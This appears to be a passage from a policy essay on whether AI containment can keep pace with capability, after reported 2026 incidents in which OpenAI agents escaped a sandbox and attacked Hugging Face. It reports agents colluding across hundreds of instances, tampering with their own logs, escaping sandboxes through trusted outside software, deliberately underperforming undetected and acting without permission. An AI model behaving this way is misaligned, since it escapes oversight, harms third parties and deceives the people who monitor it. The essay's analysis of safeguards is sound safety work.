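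Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* offers some evidence of this kind. The company writes that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood of a failure, even though its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier. Anthropic is judging its own products here, so outside confirmation would make the claim much more persuasive.

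### What a clean record is worth

A lack of known incidents does not prove that containment works. A year without one might be 90% likely if competent containment works and 75% likely if containment is falling behind. By Bayes' rule, that likelihood ratio of 0.83 would lower a 30% probability that containment is falling behind to 26%.

A clean record lowers the figure only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If nobody is looking, a clean record is equally likely either way, and the figure stays at 30%. Anthropic seemed to have a clean record in its cybersecurity tests until it searched its old runs in July 2026.

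As models improve, a lack of recorded failures may become weaker evidence that containment is working. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has warned that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people but could easily have done so. If later agents do try, a company's containment might fail without any sign of it in the logs.

A clean record can also change how people behave. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. "Normalization of deviance" means that an organization repeatedly breaks a safety norm without disaster, and people come to see the practice as normal. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. AISI did something similar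 on a smaller scale when it gave Mythos 5 open internet access based on a judgment it had made about earlier models.

### How commentators read the 2026 incidents

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, people drew opposite conclusions from the same few facts. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sorts the reactions by how they explain the break-in. Enthusiasts attributed it to how good OpenAI's models were, people worried about human extinction agreed but found this alarming, and many security specialists blamed OpenAI for being bad at its job.

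Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, belongs with the specialists. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* quotes him calling the attack "simply the outcome of OpenAI being maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Later details support him. If anything, "a little sloppy" seems too mild, because OpenAI staff had seen agents take over the package service and restarted the tests within days.

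The word "simply" is harder to defend, because sloppiness explains why there was a way out but not why about 700 agents joined an attack on another company. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. That could mean the whole industry is careless, or that ordinary care is no longer enough.

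Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, leans towards the second explanation. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he calls OpenAI's test "totally normal" and says the difference is that models are now powerful enough for a failed test to do damage outside. He also thinks OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world. These opinions are compatible, because a practice can be adequate for years and become careless when the models change. In that case, carelessness and capability are both causes.

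Klonick concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". This is exactly right for the tests at Irregular, but less accurate for the incident she was writing about, in which the agents had to find flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew of. She was writing four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. Her broader complaint, that a company describing its own control failure as a feat of its models is also advertising them, holds up better. It is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's choice of words, though it doesn't settle how capable the models are.

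Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, makes the strongest version of the carelessness argument. She says basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident" (AI Now Institute, *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), she calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and compares them with nuclear plants, where she used to audit safety systems. Operators there often "air gap" a system by physically disconnecting it from the internet.

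These statements are consistent if physical isolation is among the basic practices she has in mind, even though she blames OpenAI in one and sandboxes in the other. Independent research supports her view of sandboxes. Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, describes research on coding tools, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, in which the sandbox itself worked but the AI got around it by having trusted software outside the sandbox run code the AI had written.

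An air gap would have been feasible, and it would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents took, whatever flaws the package service had. Jessica Ji of Georgetown told Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly, which is slow and expensive but within OpenAI's means. "Perfectly" is still an overstatement, because the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, got into an Iranian nuclear facility that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Air gapping a product is also harder than air gapping a test, because customers want agents that can read their email and open web pages.

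Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, asked Booth what people should expect of "future, much more powerful models" if one at this level "cannot be contained". But the incident showed only that OpenAI had failed to contain the model in a setup with one exit and the filters off, not that nobody could contain it. Hobbhahn may not have meant "cannot" so strictly, since he also told Scientific American that a company building AI has "to be able to contain it", which would be an odd demand if he thought it impossible. His remark is well supported as a warning that developers were not ready for the models they already had.

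Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests what AI models can do in cybersecurity, told AFP (*Has AI become too powerful?*, 2026) that containment will get harder because models will get better at hiding what they do. Olson offers another mechanism, which is that a sandbox is software, all software has bugs, and models are getting better at finding them. Both mechanisms are real, but defenders also benefit from the same models. "Getting harder" is also a weaker claim than "cannot keep up", because people often manage things that are getting harder. Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, told AFP that the risk is manageable but that more capable systems are harder to supervise.

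Several of these articles also mention Claude Mythos, which emailed an Anthropic researcher from a sandbox in April. According to Gold, Anthropic had told the model to break out, and the surprise was that it could then send email. Cases like this are useful evidence about sandboxes because a deliberate attack tests a barrier more fairly than an accidental failure does.

Cotra gave the most specific warning. Writing in a personal capacity at the end of August, she judged that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. That deadline makes her forecast testable. She based it more on the agents' behavior than on the broken barriers. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, some took risks with their own tasks to help the others, and they worked on ways to tamper with their own records. These observations support the expectation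 that agents will try harder to get past barriers, but they don't show how much stronger the barriers could become in the same six months.

### Accidents that competent people still have

Another possibility, besides the carelessness hypothesis and the pace claim, is that well-run containment still fails occasionally, but not more often as models improve. Accident researchers have argued about a similar idea since the sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

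Perrow's argument concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to step in. Perrow argued that when a system has both features, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident even if the managers do everything right. He called such accidents "normal" because people should expect them, even if they are rare.

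The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the Hugging Face attack. The attack was certainly complex, since impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared package service combined in a way nobody had planned. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying the theory to a particular AI deployment has to explain which interactions mattered. The coupling in this case was also loose for a long time, since two months passed between the first message board and the break-in, with several warnings on the way. Perrow later wrote that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to be safe. OpenAI's staff had time to stop this one and did not, so by his standard it probably wasn't a normal accident.

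Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous systems with very few disasters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that AI researchers adopt a similar culture. It draws on Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who found that such organizations are preoccupied with failure and reluctant to accept simple explanations. Aircraft carrier crews stop to investigate small anomalies, but OpenAI's on-call staff had an explanation for their alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

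The two schools have never settled their dispute. Perrow's supporters can argue that a record of few disasters may be partly luck, and his critics can reply that an accident that hasn't happened yet isn't evidence. AI raises a further doubt, because aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers developed their routines over decades with equipment that changed slowly, whereas AI developers get a new, more capable model every few months.

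Suppose we assign a probability of 40% to the view that competent containment works, 30% to Perrow's possibility that it works apart from occasional accidents, and 30% to the pace claim that it cannot keep up. Then safeguards that experts had checked fail, which had a probability of 10% on the first view and 50% on each of the others. The probability of the pace claim rises from 30% to 44%, rather than to 68%, because the failure is equally likely on Perrow's view. Only a trend across generations of models, not any single failure, can distinguish between those two views, which is why the last row of the table matters so much.

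### Why the stakes matter

Whether an occasional accident is tolerable depends on how much harm it does. If containment has a 1% chance of failing in any given month, the chance that it holds for 100 months is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a safeguard that looks excellent in any one month will probably fail within nine years.

A constant risk above zero makes failure certain eventually, but a risk that keeps falling may not. If the monthly risk starts at 1% and each month's risk is 95% of the previous month's, the chance of never failing is about 82%. So whether the risk is rising or falling can matter more than where it starts.

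Anthropic says failures have become less likely, but the harm a failure could do keeps growing as Claude becomes more capable and gets more access. The overall risk could therefore rise even if containment keeps pace with capability. For example, if the probability of a failure halves while the damage triples, the expected harm goes up by half.

How far people can rely on learning from accidents also depends on the stakes. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that society may reasonably prefer an occasional accident to rebuilding a technology, and that Perrow overlooked this. That is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended living with the risks of air travel and abandoning only the technologies he thought too dangerous, such as nuclear power. The essay's example is the Morris Worm, a student's experiment that disabled about 10% of the computers on the internet in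 1988 and led the United States to set up its first emergency response team for computer attacks. The essay acknowledges that the worm did little lasting harm, because the network recovered within days. The Hugging Face attack also did fairly little harm. A 1% monthly risk of another such attack might be worth accepting for what people would learn from it, but that risk would be far too high for an irreversible failure.

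## What should be done if each claim is true?

If a safeguard failed on a known date, somebody can find out why and fix it. If containment is falling behind capability, fixes will not be enough, and developers should hold back each new model until they have evidence that they can contain it. If nobody can ever guarantee containment, people have to choose between not building the most dangerous systems, making them safe in some other way, and preparing for one to escape. Companies and lawmakers tried or proposed all of these in 2026.

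### Repairs and investigations

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack includes a plan for repairs to security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI based the security measures on the assumption that agents may take over any one sandbox, service or computer. It is cutting off its riskier training and test runs from the internet, including indirect access through shared services. It is also putting one set of network controls around each sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster of machines, so that an agent would have to defeat both. This addresses the fault, because in July the sandboxes' isolation depended on one package service.

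Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, they saw an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now aims to alert someone within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a possible problem, and the people alerted have another 30 minutes to rule out a real one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring system includes classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

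A one-hour deadline would have been short enough at Hugging Face, where agents took most of a day to go from their first commands to administrator access, but too long for the malicious package that Claude published, which did its damage in about an hour. Staff may also miss the deadline, as they did in the September training run.

The alignment measures deal with behavior that a firewall cannot change. OpenAI is rewarding models in training for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping or asking for help, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. During the attack, one agent had paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, but it resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. For incident response, OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who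 can approve restarting it.

Repairs can give false assurance. Agents were back on the internet within days of OpenAI's July repairs. The company now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These tests can find unanticipated flaws, but the models might not try their hardest. Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when OpenAI asked it to, so its failure to escape is weaker evidence that the repairs work. The committees that review the repairs also belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it, so an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

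METR wants outsiders involved in finding causes too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposes that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

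METR and Redwood's August investigation fell well short of this, since it did not cover how well the safeguards had worked. In September OpenAI published guidelines that call for experiments to find the root cause of serious misbehavior and for public disclosure of the results. The guidelines appear to leave the work to OpenAI's own researchers.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" developers have to report.

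But the statute counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the second description, and whether it did is debatable.

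In the European Union, a code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers should assess and reduce. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its Californian and European duties. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases". It may therefore not cover models like the one that ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

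Lawmakers could also set the bar too low. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 whose definition of loss of control includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Replit's agent would qualify. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to cry wolf, so they distinguish three degrees:

- deviation, which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain
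- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction

By their standard, the 2026 incidents were deviations. But a law that ignored deviations would leave out most of the evidence about why containment fails. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, and AI regulators could collect reports of deviations without calling each one a loss of control.

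### Making training and release wait for evidence

If containment is falling behind, a company that repairs a sandbox and then trains a stronger model may be no safer than before. OpenAI's pause in August was partly a response to that problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability on the company's scale. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment on a smaller scale. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that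 it was tightening its standards because models were becoming more capable, not only because of the attack.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot. That pause seems to have ended. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* calls it temporary and says OpenAI has announced more powerful models since. The company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This was a decision about alignment, and OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

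A short pause does little if capability keeps improving faster than containment. In the earlier example, where capability gains two points a year and containment gains one, the barrier's lead shrinks by a point a year. If developers stop work on capability for two weeks but keep improving their barriers, the lead grows slightly, then takes another two weeks to shrink back to where it was, so the pause delays the decline by four weeks in total. To hold the failure rate steady, developers would have to pause capability work for half of every year or make containment improve twice as fast.

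A more lasting approach is to make each step depend on evidence. Companies in other dangerous industries do this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

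卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case for a training run, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, every affected run has to pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not use of the models inside the company or by customers.

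By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that it reviewed safety before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. It also said it thought frontier training should have no live internet access. It did not claim that its safety cases met aviation's standard. The quality of a safety case matters because the argument can rest on a false assumption, as OpenAI's did for the September run. The vetoes also belong to executives whose company loses money when training stops.

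If the pace claim is true, the most important part of a safety case is the evidence that a barrier holds against the model it is supposed to contain. By the rule of three, a developer who claims that the model will escape in fewer than one run in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent runs of that model without an escape, and results from the previous model would not be enough.

### Who else has to slow down?

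A developer that waits for evidence may lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't wait. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI's chief executive said his company would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that "pacing is not stopping".

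An open letter also called for slowing down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits it mostly to two organizations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and says it brought the AI companies a little closer to the people who want a pause. Some people suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter. The post treats this as a conspiracy theory, but the suspicion is understandable because a slowdown could protect whichever companies are already ahead.

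On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor the model. Developers would track progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

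Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Much of agents' recent improvement has depended on such reasoning, so a model could become much better at escaping without crossing a threshold. OpenAI also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Amodei had published proposals for legislation a few hours earlier.

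One objection to a pause is that it shifts work to less careful developers. The strength of this objection depends partly on how likely that shift is and how much riskier those developers are. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1% chance of a serious escape, and a careless rival's equivalent has a 4% chance. If a pause halves the careful developer's risk but also gives the rival a one-in-seven chance of building the model first, the overall risk is still 1%. If the rival's chance of being first is higher than that, the pause increases the overall risk, unless the rival pauses too.

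OpenAI proposes common standards so that a company can take precautions without falling behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. In September, thezvi also suggested a simpler arrangement, in which Anthropic, then ahead, could hold back its strongest models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Holding back would do a leader little harm while it stayed ahead. But neither idea binds a company that refuses to take part, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration.

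### If nobody can guarantee containment

The impossibility claim justifies a ban only if a single failure would be unacceptable. People use aircraft, for example, without a guarantee that they will never crash. A single failure is much more likely to be unacceptable with a superintelligence than with today's coding agents.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced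 one in the US Congress. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom pass without government support. No government had enacted a ban by early October 2026.

Opponents argue that nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins, and that a ban would drive research underground. Supporters point to the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly helpful, because nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, while a data centre training a forbidden model may look the same as one serving customers. A treaty could instead limit computing power, which the Californian and European thresholds already use as their measure. This would be easier to check because training the largest models takes so much hardware, but a fixed limit would become less effective as developers learned to get more capability from the same computing power.

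AI companies have also made conditional promises. In their November post, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI said it thinks nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement until it is safe. Each developer judges whether the condition of its own promise has been met, so outsiders have little to enforce.

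Keeping systems narrow is a less drastic response. Stix and colleagues recommend that people consider where they use a system, what it can reach and what they permit it to do, and that they ask of each tool whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. Limiting a particular system in this way can allow a much stronger guarantee, but makes the system somewhat less useful. Their advice also accounts for the possibility that a future system might persuade its users to give it more access.

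Another option is to rely on alignment, so that an AI would not try to do harm if it got out. OpenAI relies on alignment more as a model moves from training, where sandboxes matter most, to wide use. But it concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during the research phase, and Altman and Brockman warn that humans could lose control of even a well-aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. Stix and colleagues add that solving alignment would not rule out ordinary malfunctions.

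Finally, people can prepare to regain control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". "Extremely costly" cases need a response plan. No plan would help in an "impossible" case, so he recommends making changes in advance that would allow recovery. For example, engineers could install a physical power shutoff that no software can override.

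By "impossible", Gruetzemacher means that people cannot regain control afterwards, whereas the impossibility claim is about guarantees made beforehand. In July, OpenAI had no guarantee that its sandboxes would hold, but it could still stop the runs.

He divides recoverable cases by whether an AI is deliberately working against people or control has slipped by accident, for instance because many agents interact too fast for anyone to supervise. An accident should end when something breaks the connection between the systems, so automatic circuit breakers suit it. An adversary adapts, so responders need measures they can escalate. His main examples, by severity, are:

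| Class | AI working against people | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, limits on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

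Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responding to a Class 1 or 2 incident would be extremely damaging, and for the most severe incidents he accepts catastrophic damage if the alternative is extinction. A government might hesitate until it was too late. He therefore wants countries to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies first, which would make a shutdown more bearable and leaders more willing to order one. He argues that such preparation is politically easier than a pause. That is probably true of backup generators and food reserves, but less so of a plan to turn off a country's electricity.

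### The cost of acting on the wrong claim

Mistaking a careless failure for proof that containment is impossible can make people less safe. In Irregular's tests, a single wrong setting left the machines online. Someone who concluded from the break-ins in those tests that nothing can contain an AI would have little reason to check the setting, and models already in use would stay poorly contained while legislators argued about a ban.

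The opposite mistake is to treat a growing gap as a series of unrelated bugs. While failures are still rare, engineers can blame almost every one on a particular flaw and fix it, so they might not notice the trend until a large share of runs is failing.

People can also confuse the pace claim with the impossibility claim. If containment is only developing slowly, a permanent ban gives up systems that people could have used safely after a few more years of work. If a guarantee is impossible, waiting for better test results will never produce one, because even a million clean runs show only that failure is rare. Reviewers who forget this might approve a system whose first escape would be irreversible.

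People can act without being certain which claim is true. A precaution that helps only if the pace claim is true is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the claim is true. If that probability is 30%, a measure that would prevent $1 billion of damage is worth up to $300 million. Even people who doubt the claim therefore have reason to support cheap precautions. People who agree about the incidents can still disagree about a pause, because some think the possible harm includes extinction and others think it would be similar to the Hugging Face incident.

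### Measures that help whichever claim is true

Limiting each agent to the access its task requires would have prevented several of the recorded failures. It would also give a stronger model fewer ways to escape and reduce the damage if it escaped anyway. The same is true of independent barriers. Neither measure depends on a forecast, though both make research slower and agents less convenient to use.

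An automatic stop is useful for similar reasons, and developers should test it as often as they test the sandbox. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, when it was needed. In a simple drill, developers could trigger a false alert during a real training run without telling anyone on duty, and measure how long the run takes to stop.

Developers also need records that agents cannot alter, because agents have begun working on ways to tamper with them. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can change them afterwards. If companies shared those records with outside investigators and published the number of runs as well as the number of failures, other developers could repair the same faults before their own agents found them. Researchers could also begin to measure whether containment is keeping up with the agents' abilities.

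The blogger behind thezvi doubted that OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases would be enough, but thought that following them in full would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was. The guidelines would be easier to judge if OpenAI published a completed safety case with the dissenting report attached.
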